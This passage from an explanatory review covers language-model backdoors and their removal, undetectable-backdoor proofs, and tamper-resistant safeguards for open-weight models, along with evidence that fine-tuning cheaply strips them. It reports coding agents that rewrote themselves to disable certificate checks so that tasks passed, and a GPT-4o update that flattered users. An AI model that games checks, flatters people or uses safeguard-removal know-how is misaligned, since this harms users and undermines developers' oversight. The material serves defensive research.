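Kim and colleagues propose an alternative, NEEDLE, that edits the weights without any training. It relies on the model's *activations*, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. In outline:

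1. The owner runs the model on many prompts, with and without the trigger, and averages the activations at each layer for each group.
2. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *b*, in which the trigger pushes the activations. The owner scales *b* to length 1.
3. The owner changes the weight matrices *W* that write to each layer's output, so that they can no longer push in this direction:

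W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

The term bᵀW measures how much *W* contributes along *b*, and the formula subtracts exactly that contribution.

In one test, this simple version cut the attack's success to 5.5%, but the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by 14 percentage points. The backdoor's direction overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse such requests. NEEDLE therefore identifies four refusal directions in each layer and subtracts only along the part of *b* at right angles to them. It edits the layers one at a time and corrects for the side effects of earlier edits. With these changes, the increase in the same test was 5.8 points.

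Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four other methods on two models with about 4 billion parameters each. They planted six backdoors, one at a time, that made the model insult the user, refuse ordinary requests or insert a secret key into code. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after each repair, averaged over the six backdoors.

| Repair | Needs the trigger? | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
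|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| CROW (fine-tuning that discourages abrupt changes between layers) | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| BD-VAX (suppresses suspicious parts, then fine-tunes) | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| Unlearning with the trigger inserted | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

CROW had a good result on Gemma, but it also lowered the model's performance on standard tests by about 15% and made it answer many more harmful requests. NEEDLE reduced performance by less than 1% on both models.

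Results varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. Unlearning almost eliminated the backdoor that made Qwen refuse ordinary requests, which still worked in 0.5% of tests, compared with up to 15.5% after NEEDLE. NEEDLE tries to preserve refusals, the very behaviour that has to be removed in that attack. But NEEDLE completely removed the code backdoors, while unlearning left them working in 84% to 92% of tests, probably because it used general prompts rather than coding tasks. An owner who knows the trigger should therefore test the repaired model on the kind of work the attacker was targeting. Kim and colleagues used only published attack methods, so none of the backdoors was designed to survive NEEDLE.

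### Reconstructing the trigger from examples

After an incident, the owner may have records of the inputs that caused the bad behaviour. If the model wrongly approved a set of invoices that all contain the same unusual phrase, the trigger is easy to guess. A trigger based on writing style is harder to identify. Blocking individual examples doesn't help because the attacker can write new ones, so the owner needs the general rule that separates triggers from other inputs.

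Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned data, the rule for recognising its trigger is no harder for a defender to learn than it was for the model. The model learns the rule by training on the attacker's labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without. A defender with as many labelled examples of the same kind can repeat that training and get a model that recognises triggers just as well.

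Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models classified 86% to 94% of new lists correctly, and the defender's models 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the rule multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the results, and checked the remainder after dividing the total by 1,024. Both sides' models did no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule, so the backdoor did not work on new lists.

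In practice, the difficulty is getting the examples. Kaneko also tried a defender who had only the backdoored model and used PICCOLO, an existing tool that searches for text likely to set off a backdoor. Each trigger in this test was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. With one or two strings, this defender needed no more examples than one who knew the true labels. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many, and with ten, most attempts reached the limit of 10,000 examples without succeeding.

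The owner could use a reconstructed rule to block triggered inputs, or to write the triggered prompts that unlearning and NEEDLE require, but the rule doesn't repair the model by itself.

### Removing a backdoor with an unknown trigger

Often a model's owner only suspects a backdoor and has no examples of it. For this case, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting a second backdoor and removing both together. The defender picks a dummy trigger, trains the model to misbehave when the trigger appears, and then trains it to behave well on the same trigger.

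This can work because backdoors with the same purpose change a model's activations in similar ways. Iwahana and colleagues compared the directions of these changes on a scale where 1 means identical. In the middle and later layers, two backdoors with the same type of trigger scored 0.8 to 1.0. Those with different types of trigger, such as a nonsense word and a writing style, often scored 0.6 to 0.8. Training that disables the dummy backdoor therefore tends to disable the hidden one too.

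They tested the method on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using backdoors that made the models answer harmful requests. The hidden triggers worked in 55% to 93% of tests before the repair and in 0% to 7% afterwards. Helpfulness stayed about the same for Llama and Qwen but fell for Mistral, from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10. The dummy made a large difference on Llama, where ordinary fine-tuning on refusals left the hidden triggers working in 24% to 88% of tests.

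After CROW was applied, backdoors still worked 76% to 91% of the time on Llama, but only 5% of the time on Gemma in tests by Kim and colleagues. The two teams planted different backdoors, but the gap is still a reason not to trust a removal method on a model it hasn't been tested on.

The dummy method requires the defender to know what the attacker wants. Removing a dummy backdoor that produced insults did not reliably remove one that disabled refusals. The wholesale company would have to guess that its attacker wanted invoices approved, or plant several dummies for different purposes, which would take more computation and might make the model less useful. Iwahana and colleagues did not test the method against attackers who knew about it. They might design a backdoor that changes the activations in an unusual way, so that removing the dummy leaves it intact.

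### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

An agent can also acquire lasting harmful behavior without any change to its weights. Some experimental coding agents test themselves on programming tasks, rewrite their own tools and instructions to improve their score, and repeat this over many generations. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) studied what happens when an attacker supplies the tasks. The title refers to Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture about a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) that reinserted its own backdoor whenever someone rebuilt it from clean source code.

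In the poisoned tasks, the agent had to fetch data over a secure web connection, which normally involves checking a certificate to confirm the server's identity. The test servers' certificates failed this check, so an agent could pass the tasks only by turning the check off. Within 4 to 12 generations, agents had written themselves tools or instructions that did so. They then turned the check off on new tasks with valid certificates, in 30 out of 30 attempts for each successful combination of agent and model.

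One of the three agents, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), was vulnerable to the attack only after the researchers changed a prompt that had discouraged task-specific improvements. Even then, the attack failed with two of the three language models they tested in the DGM.

Roesner and Kohno then took one contaminated version of each agent and let it keep improving itself on other tasks. The table shows how many of 30 new programs still turned off the check.

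| Tasks used for further improvement | DGM (modified) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Similar tasks with valid certificates | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security tasks, including one on certificates | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks designed to penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The tasks with valid certificates had no effect because a program that skips the check still fetches the data correctly, so the agent lost no points for skipping it. The general security tasks failed because the certificate task didn't mention secure connections. Nothing in its wording prompted the agent to use its bad tool or instruction, so the agent passed about half the time and had little reason to change.

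The only tasks that helped were those written with knowledge of the poison. Only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. SICA kept a milder version that applied only to tasks involving untrusted certificates. The DGM wrote a second, safe tool but kept the old one and sometimes used it.

These agents are easier to repair than a model with poisoned weights. The owner can restore the tools and instructions saved before the poisoned tasks, but loses any later improvements. Before the attack, none of the three agents had turned off the check in 15 test programs. Tools and instructions are also readable, and Roesner and Kohno expect ordinary code scanners to find this flaw easily. Language models were less reliable reviewers. The three that review each change in SICA approved the harmful instruction. When the researchers added a fourth to look for security problems, it approved turning off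 the check in one generation and objected in the next.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a defender can't always detect a backdoor. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell applicants a small change to their application that guarantees approval, such as a different last digit in the loan amount.

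Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction works on any such model. The company adds a component that checks whether certain small details of the application form a valid digital signature, and reverses the decision if they do. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one application on which the altered model and the original disagree, so testing the model's answers won't reveal the backdoor. An expert who examines the weights might still notice the added component. Further training may not remove it, because the researchers also show how to make the backdoor survive the usual training updates.

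The second construction is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple models whose training starts from random numbers. The company follows the prescribed training method on the bank's own data but chooses the "random" numbers in a special way. Telling them from truly random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. In a lecture, *Backdoors in ML* (2026), Neekon Vafa of MIT describes a newer result of this kind for some deep networks, which requires the first layer to be random and to compress the input.

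These proofs don't contradict Kaneko's, because here the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers, not just the data labels. The problem also extends to language models. Kaneko cites 2024 work in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

The bank could prevent the second attack by supplying the random numbers and requiring a cryptographic proof that the company used them. Vafa considers such proofs far from practical for large models. They also can't protect against poisoned data, and neither can repeating parts of a training run.

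### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces methods that remove a backdoor without first finding it. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The methods work only when the correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns, the simplest being a linear function.

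Suppose a program P should take a whole number from 0 to 100, multiply it by 3, and return the remainder after division by 101. An attacker has made P return wrong answers for five of these inputs, about 5%. For example, P returns 99 for the input 20, when the correct answer is 60.

The user can avoid asking about 20 directly. For any number *r*, the correct answers satisfy

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

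where all calculations use remainders after division by 101. The user picks *r* at random, say 50, and asks P about 70 and 50. P returns 8 and 49. The difference is −41, and adding 101 gives 60, the correct answer.

This fails only if 70 or 50 is also among the corrupted inputs. Whatever *x* is, both *x* + *r* and *r* are equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. Each therefore has a 5% chance of hitting a corrupted input, and the chance that at least one does is at most 10%. If the user repeats the calculation with 11 independent values of *r* and takes the majority answer, the result is wrong only if at least six trials fail. The chance of that is about 0.03%:

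Σ C(11, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹¹⁻ᵏ for k = 6 to 11 ≈ 0.0003

The attacker can choose which inputs to corrupt, and even which question the user has to ask, but can't predict *r*. The user never learns which inputs are corrupted or whether any are. This takes 22 calls to the program instead of one.

The same trick fails with ordinary decimal numbers, because *x* + *r* may fall outside the range the model was built for, and the distribution of *x* + *r* depends on *x*. Goldwasser and colleagues solve this by choosing two random points on a line through *x*, so that each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. They then extend the line between the model's two answers to estimate the answer at *x*. Small errors in those answers grow roughly in proportion to the number of input variables, *n*. For polynomials of degree *d*, the method uses more points, and the guaranteed limit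 on the error grows by a factor of about (nd²)ᵈ, which is 16 million for 1,000 variables and degree 2. They also give a method that produces a complete clean model for some functions with yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees.

All these methods require the model to be right on most inputs, which the owner can check with little effort using fresh examples. They also require the true answers to be close to a function of the right type, which the owner may have to assume. A method is useful only if it also takes less work than training a new model. The basic linear method easily meets this requirement because it needs no new training examples.

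### Why language models lack the necessary structure

The linear example works because the answer to one question follows from the answers to two random ones. Computer scientists call this property *random self-reducibility*. Nobody knows a similar rule for language. The company can't add a random text to an invoice, ask the model about two unrelated documents, and subtract the answers to learn whether the invoice is genuine. Majority voting is also difficult, as it was for groups of agents, because correct answers may be worded differently.

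Rewording the same question several times is a poor substitute. The reworded versions all stay close to the original, so an attacker can design a backdoor that responds to all of them, such as one triggered by any mention of a certain supplier. Goldwasser and colleagues raise the same objection to *randomised smoothing*, which averages a model's answers over slightly altered inputs. Their methods avoid the problem because each question they put to the model, taken on its own, is random and unrelated to the input the attacker chose.

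Vafa lists as an open question whether natural language is random self-reducible in any meaningful sense. Some of the invoice agent's tasks, such as adding up the lines of an invoice, are random self-reducible, but an ordinary program can do them without a language model.

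## Keeping or restoring safeguards when the weights are changed

Changing a model's weights can add a backdoor, and it can weaken or erase the refusals that developers trained into the model. An attacker may weaken the refusals on purpose by training the model on harmful examples, and an owner may do it by accident while teaching the model a new task. An owner who still runs the model can measure the damage and repair it. Once an attacker has a private copy of the weights, nobody else can repair that copy, and the developer can only hope that the safeguards are hard to remove.

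### When the owner still runs the model

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even without an attack. For example, the wholesale company might fine-tune its agent's model on another year of invoices, and the model might then agree to forge an invoice when it used to refuse. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found that even fine-tuning on harmless data made them comply with harmful requests more often, with little loss of ability.

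The company can detect the change by giving the model the same harmful requests before and after each fine-tuning run. The simplest repair is to restore the earlier weights. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, according to the review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

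Going back also discards whatever the model learned from the new invoices. To keep that learning, the company can repeat the fine-tuning with examples of refusals mixed in, or with a penalty for drifting away from safe behaviour. It can also repair the finished model by training it to refuse again or by editing only the weights that seem responsible. Hossain and colleagues describe these options but don't measure how well the repairs work or how much ability the model loses. The loss may vary as much as it did for backdoor removal, so after a repair the company has to repeat its ordinary invoice tests as well as the harmful requests.

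A defence can also prepare the model before an attack. Hossain and colleagues simulated a mild attack in which 2% of the fine-tuning data was harmful and training stopped after at most 64 steps (updates of the weights). They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a specific and convincing answer. A defence called Booster, which trains a model so that a simulated harmful step has less effect, cut the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. On the chat version of Llama-3-8B, Booster lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by about 8 percentage points.

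Against a full-strength attack, the same defence left scores of at least 0.82. Booster may therefore help a company that controls the training and misses a few poisoned examples, but it offers little protection against someone who can train on any data they choose.

### When the attacker has the weights

If an attacker has stolen the weights, or the developer has published them, a content filter outside the model is useless because the attacker can choose not to run it. The same applies to any program meant to check the model and restore its refusals. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but the attacker can study them in private, try to remove them as many times as the budget allows, and keep whichever attempt works.

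The developer of an open-weight model has to choose a defence before release and can't change it afterwards. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update but cannot recall its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removing them onerous.

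A developer can try to preserve safeguards by withholding part of the model. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes leaving most weights open to users while protecting a small part that is critical for safety, for instance by encrypting it. Its threat model excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected part, arguing that this requires far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. But these are the attackers a developer would worry about most. A developer can instead keep some layers on its own server, but Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small private parts of small models. Nobody has established how much harder this becomes as the model or the hidden part grows. Keeping layers on a server also delays every answer, because the user's copy has to communicate with the server.

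### Training against simulated attacks

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to build resistance to tampering into the weights. Their method, TAR, simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model so that the safeguard still works after them. They mainly wanted a model that lacks knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

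1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard. Here this was training that pushed the model's activations on dangerous text towards random values.
2. In the *inner loop*, a simulated attacker takes the current weights and fine-tunes them for 64 steps to recover the dangerous knowledge.
3. The developer measures how far the attack succeeded, and calculates how to change the weights so that it would have succeeded less. Working backwards through all 64 steps may not be feasible. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, and applies the correction calculated for the attacked model directly to the original one.
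4. The developer averages these corrections over several attacks and adds another that preserves ordinary ability.
5. In the *outer loop*, the developer updates the original weights, discards the attacked versions and starts again. The weapons experiments repeated this 750 times.

The training looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × E[T(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × R(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over different attacks. T is low when the safeguard still works after the attack. R measures lost ability by adding the model's prediction error on ordinary text to the squared distance between its activations and those it had before this training. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between T and R, and for biology they were 4 and 1.

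The choice of T made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for maximizing the attacker's prediction error, the error rose sharply during the first few steps of the attack and then fell again. Rewarding *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its predictions evenly over many possible words, worked better. It eventually hindered the simulated attacker at every step.

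The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent. The scores for dangerous subjects come from multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. The last column is an average over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, each with 500 steps by default.

| Subject | Other subjects, without TAR | Other subjects, with TAR | Dangerous subject, without TAR | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, after attack |
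|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67.3 | 54.7 | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 68.2 | 56.5 | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2 | 60.7 | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

An earlier method, RMU, brought the biology score down to 31.2%, but the attacks raised it to 64.9%. TAR was much more durable in these tests, but it lowered scores on other subjects by 10.6 percentage points. It protected refusals less well. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. TAR also lowered the conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

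### How the claims held up

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated its tests on the published biology model. They ran three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random numbers that affect training. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the new runs, the best attempt at each attack exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model's score, so an attacker could defeat the safeguard by repeating the same attack a few times.

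Qi and colleagues found the same weakness in RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful requests towards random noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their test code always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi's team shuffled the examples, the best of five attempts made the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one at two of the three training speeds they tried. Attacks on both defences also became more reliable when Qi's team replaced each developer team's own training program with a widely used one.

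Some of the dangerous knowledge had apparently never been removed. Fine-tuning the TAR model on text unrelated to weapons largely restored its score on the biology questions, although this text could not have taught it the answers. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to bring back much of the harmful behaviour. The first published TAR model scored above 45% without any fine-tuning when the testers put the questions in a chat format and read its full answers, instead of checking which letter it ranked highest.

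Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works partly by making the first few steps of an attack unstable, an obstacle that more careful training can avoid. They also object to averaging over attacks. Only 2 of TAR's original 28 test attacks used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small addition to the weights, so the average hid that this method largely broke the defence. The worst case matters more than the average because an attacker will use whichever method works.

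Tamirisa and colleagues responded in part. They released a second biology model that no longer revealed its knowledge when the format changed, but it was oversensitive to harmless biology questions. In the later version of their paper, they cite the re-evaluation and claim resistance to hundreds of fine-tuning steps instead of thousands. They acknowledge that results vary with the type and speed of fine-tuning, and argue that developers can patch particular weaknesses by adding new attacks to the training.

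A claim can be useful without covering every attack if it states its limits. Qi and colleagues compare this with burglary ratings for safes, such as TL-15, which means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

### Longer attacks and wider tests

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, asked what happens if the attacker trains for longer. They reviewed fifteen defences and argued that each protects only against the attack its designers had in mind. Some keep the model safe as long as the weights stay close to their released values, and others, like TAR, train against attacks of limited length. An attacker who trains past either limit reaches weights the defence never covered.

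They tested six of the defences on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, at three training speeds. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful after the attack than at release, with an average rise of 0.37 on the same 0-to-1 scale as before. A defence could still have helped if an undefended model would have become even more harmful, but on Llama-3.1-8B at the highest speed, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. The best result came from a defence called VAA, which kept harmfulness low throughout on the model Zephyr, but not on the other models.

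Hossain and colleagues tried nine types of attack on each of their 21 models and searched through many training settings for each type. They counted an attack as successful only if the model kept at least 90% of its MMLU-Pro score, because a harmful model that has lost its abilities is of limited use to an attacker. In the worst case for each model, harmfulness still exceeded 0.74.

TAR reduced the worst-case score by 0.12, but the TAR model answered only about 18% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly before any attack, compared with about 45% for the original model. About 8 points of this drop came from answers in the wrong format. The drop is still much larger than the 10.6 points in TAR's own tests, and few developers would accept it for such a small gain. Larger models were no safer. One type of attack raised the score of Llama-3-70B to 0.93 and that of the 8-billion-parameter version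 to 0.83.

These tests mostly involve fine-tuning, which attackers don't always need. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that two types of attack using very little computation raised success rates against such defences from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. Another benchmark, *TamperTest*, measures safety and ability throughout an attack instead of only before and after it, so it can show whether a defence that eventually failed still delayed the attacker.

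### Models that lose their abilities when misused

Some developers accept that an attacker will succeed in making the model harmful, and try to make it useless at the same time. Zloczower and colleagues describe three such *self-destructing* designs:

- CTRAP simulates one harmful training step, then trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error word.
- SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. Fine-tuning that reverses this habit should also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.
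- SEAM arranges the weights so that training which improves harmful answers makes ordinary answers worse.

SEAM relies on *gradients*, which give the direction in which a small change to the weights increases the model's error fastest. Let *h* be the gradient of the error on harmful tasks and *c* the gradient of the error on ordinary tasks. An attacker who takes a small step of size η to reduce the harmful error changes the weights by −η*h*. The error on ordinary tasks then changes by approximately

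−η (h · c)

If *h* and *c* point in roughly opposite directions, h · c is negative and the change is positive, so the model gets worse at ordinary tasks. But this holds only near the released weights, because the gradients change as the weights move and may no longer oppose each other after enough steps. The attacker can also choose training data and objectives that the designers did not expect.

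A file of weights contains nothing that can enforce the collapse, unlike the FlexHEG enclosure, which has its own sensors and battery. The longer attacks covered six defences in 72 runs, including 24 runs against CTRAP and SDD, and every run ended with a more harmful model. In several runs, harmfulness rose only as ability fell, as intended for a self-destructing model, but most defences only delayed the attacker. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, SDD left the average harmfulness of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct within 0.04 of the undefended models.

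### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusals and unlearning are meant to suppress what the model has already learned. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, so that an attacker has to teach the model the subject rather than just recover suppressed knowledge.

Filtering the training data has produced the most durable safeguards so far. According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have usually undone the best fine-tuning and unlearning safeguards within dozens of steps of further training, and the most resistant lasted several hundred. Models trained on filtered data have resisted thousands of steps. The best-known example is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which used several stages of filtering to remove material related to biological threats. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training the model, but it also removed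 many harmless documents.

Filtering training data seems to work best when it covers a whole field of science or engineering. It has done little to make models durably less toxic or more likely to refuse, and it has also failed for some narrow scientific topics. A form of filtering that OpenAI tested on gpt-oss was ineffective. Casper and colleagues point out that developers rarely disclose how much data they removed, so it is hard to say why one filter works and another doesn't. Developers may also discover a mistake only after a long training run, and correcting it could mean retraining the model from the beginning. Filtering is also difficult in cybersecurity because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

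A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it. The *Deep Ignorance* model answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt included a textbook or paper containing the answer. An attacker could therefore connect such a model to a search tool instead of retraining it. The filtered model may be worse than an expert model at finding and judging the right documents, just as human novices are worse at this than experts, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

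### Proofs about slowing an attacker down

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a developer can guarantee that fine-tuning will be slow. The analysis depends on *curvature*, which is how quickly the slope of the model's error changes as the weights change. High curvature forces an attacker to take small steps, because a large one would overshoot. For ordinary training, the bound on the number of steps grows with the square of the curvature, so ten times the curvature raises the bound 100-fold. For the best possible method of this type, under favourable conditions, the bound grows only with the square root of the curvature, so the same increase raises it about threefold.

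SpecDef increases the curvature without changing the model's answers. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by 3. The developer can replace this with two operations that multiply by 3,000 and then by 0.001. The result is the same, but raising the second number by 0.001 now doubles the output. Training has to use tiny steps to avoid such jumps, and at that step size the model's other weights hardly move. SpecDef makes this kind of change in selected layers, and took less than 15 seconds to alter ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model.

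The guarantee covers people who fine-tune the model without trying to defeat SpecDef. The same paper proves that an attacker who knows enough about the method can restore fast training, with effort that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. In the simple example, the attacker could merge the two operations back into one. The result applies to a broad class of defences that work by slowing training down, so a stronger defence would have to work in some other way. It does not cover attackers who can afford to train their own model from scratch.

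The paper's measurements suggest that earlier methods achieve little delay. At the second-highest of five training speeds, nine defences lasted between 23 and 70 steps before the model's accuracy on the biology questions returned to 61–64%. TAR lasted 66 steps. At the lowest speed, the accuracy of the model protected by TAR was still only 31% after 510 steps, but an attacker can choose a higher speed.

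A related proof concerns filtering and unlearning. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, show that a model can contain nothing about a subject and still be arranged so that it learns the subject quickly. They construct an example that contains no harmful information, by two different measures, but recovers the harmful ability in a single training step. This doesn't contradict the good results for filtered models, since the example was built to make a mathematical point. But it means that a developer can't certify a filtered model just by showing that the information is gone, and also has to establish something about how the model responds to training.

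### What the delay costs an attacker

Even thousands of fine-tuning steps may be cheap. The essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200, or 2 cents per step. At that price, an attacker could remove a safeguard that lasts 300 steps for $6. These figures are for a relatively small model, and each step costs more on a larger one. The essay's author knew of no rigorous study of whether larger models also need more steps. Collecting suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle than the computation, but Casper and colleagues consider this uncertain.

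Once one attacker removes a model's safeguards and publishes the altered weights, others don't have to repeat the work. People have already shared thousands of text models fine-tuned to remove safeguards. Delaying removal is therefore most useful against someone who wants to keep a harmful model secret, or who lacks the skill to alter one and can't find a suitable copy.

A developer therefore learns most by attacking its own model before release, while it can still change the defence. Casper and colleagues found only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it this way with harmful fine-tuning. They also suggest releasing models in stages, first to a limited group or through the developer's own servers. If a serious problem appears then, the developer can still withdraw the model and repair it.

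## Automated diagnosis and patching

After restoring a machine, its keys and its memory, the owner still has to fix the flaw that let the attacker in. Software developers have traditionally done this work. Researchers have automated parts of it since the 2000s, first with rules learned from a program's normal behaviour and more recently with language models.

### Learning repairs from normal behaviour

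Perkins, Kim and colleagues (2009), in *Automatically patching errors in deployed software*, described ClearView, a system that repairs running Windows programs without their source code or any human help. It deals with attacks that corrupt a program's memory. In a *buffer overflow*, for example, a program writes more data than the reserved space can hold and overwrites whatever comes next, which can let an attacker run their own code. ClearView works in five steps:

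1. It watches the program during normal use and records *invariants*, which are conditions that held every time. One might be that a certain number is never negative.
2. Monitors look for two signs of an attack: a jump to code that the program shouldn't run, and a write outside the reserved memory. If they find one, they stop the program before the attacker's code can run.
3. ClearView adds checks for the invariants near the point of failure. When the attack comes again, it notes which of them fail.
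4. It writes several small patches that enforce the failed invariants. A patch may change a value to one that the invariant allows, skip a function call or leave a function early.
5. It tries the patches one at a time, discards any that crash the program or don't stop the failure, and keeps the best.

One attack on the Firefox browser made it look up a list entry at a negative position, which led to memory that the attacker had filled. The position had never been negative in normal use, so ClearView's patch changed negative positions to zero. Firefox then fetched a valid entry and kept running.

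An attack must occur at least four times before ClearView has a working patch. ClearView blocks the attack each time, but the program also stops. Computers that run the same program can share patches, so most of them can get the patch without being attacked first.

In February 2008, eleven engineers from the security company Sparta tested ClearView for DARPA, the US defence research agency. They had its source code and its developers' notes on its weaknesses. They attacked Firefox with ten exploits, and ClearView blocked all ten and patched seven. Perkins and colleagues later got it to patch two more, one by changing a setting and the other by giving it more normal runs to learn from. Patching the last exploit required an invariant about a sum of lengths, which ClearView could not express. A successful patch took 4.9 minutes on average, at a time when developers needed about 28 days to produce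 and distribute one.

The engineers also tried to make ClearView's patches harm Firefox. They could not make ClearView patch Firefox when there was no attack, or apply a lasting patch that changed how Firefox displayed any of 57 ordinary web pages. ClearView generated some harmful patches, but it discarded them after they caused crashes.

ClearView had learned its invariants from twelve web pages chosen to exercise parts of Firefox related to known flaws. The test was easier than real use in that respect, and the results are weaker evidence about flaws in parts those pages did not exercise. Pages also took three times as long to load with all the monitors on, and learning slowed the browser by a factor of about 300.

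Perkins and colleagues recommend such repairs for programs that have to stay available and can tolerate some variation in their results. Accounting software is a poor candidate. If a patch changed a negative amount to zero, the program would keep running but might pay the wrong sum. ClearView also wouldn't detect the false bank details in the invoice agent's notes, because writing them involves no illegal jump or memory error.

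### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA later ran a two-year competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, for systems that use language models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help on real programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws.

Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Patches took 45 minutes on average. Some early accounts give lower percentages because the organisers first counted 70 planted flaws.

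DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, not per patch. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts four kinds of success as tasks: proving that a flaw exists, patching it, judging a report from another tool, and correctly linking such findings. The teams spent about $359,000 in total on computing and language models.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18, with 11 patches. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the competition's full records and counted 25, of which the systems patched 12. After the final, the teams kept searching and had found another 83 by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

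Most of the systems followed a similar procedure. They searched for an input that crashed the program, often by *fuzzing*, which means running the program on huge numbers of altered inputs. A language model then looked for the cause and wrote a patch. The system rebuilt the program, checked that the input no longer crashed it, and usually ran the project's own tests. If any check failed, the model received the error messages and tried again.

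Reliability mattered as much as clever methods. Team Atlanta won with 393 points to Trail of Bits' 219, largely because its system kept working while its closest rivals' systems stopped partway through. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only basic techniques would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably. A system that repairs others after an attack would need to be just as reliable under worse conditions.

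### Patches that pass their tests

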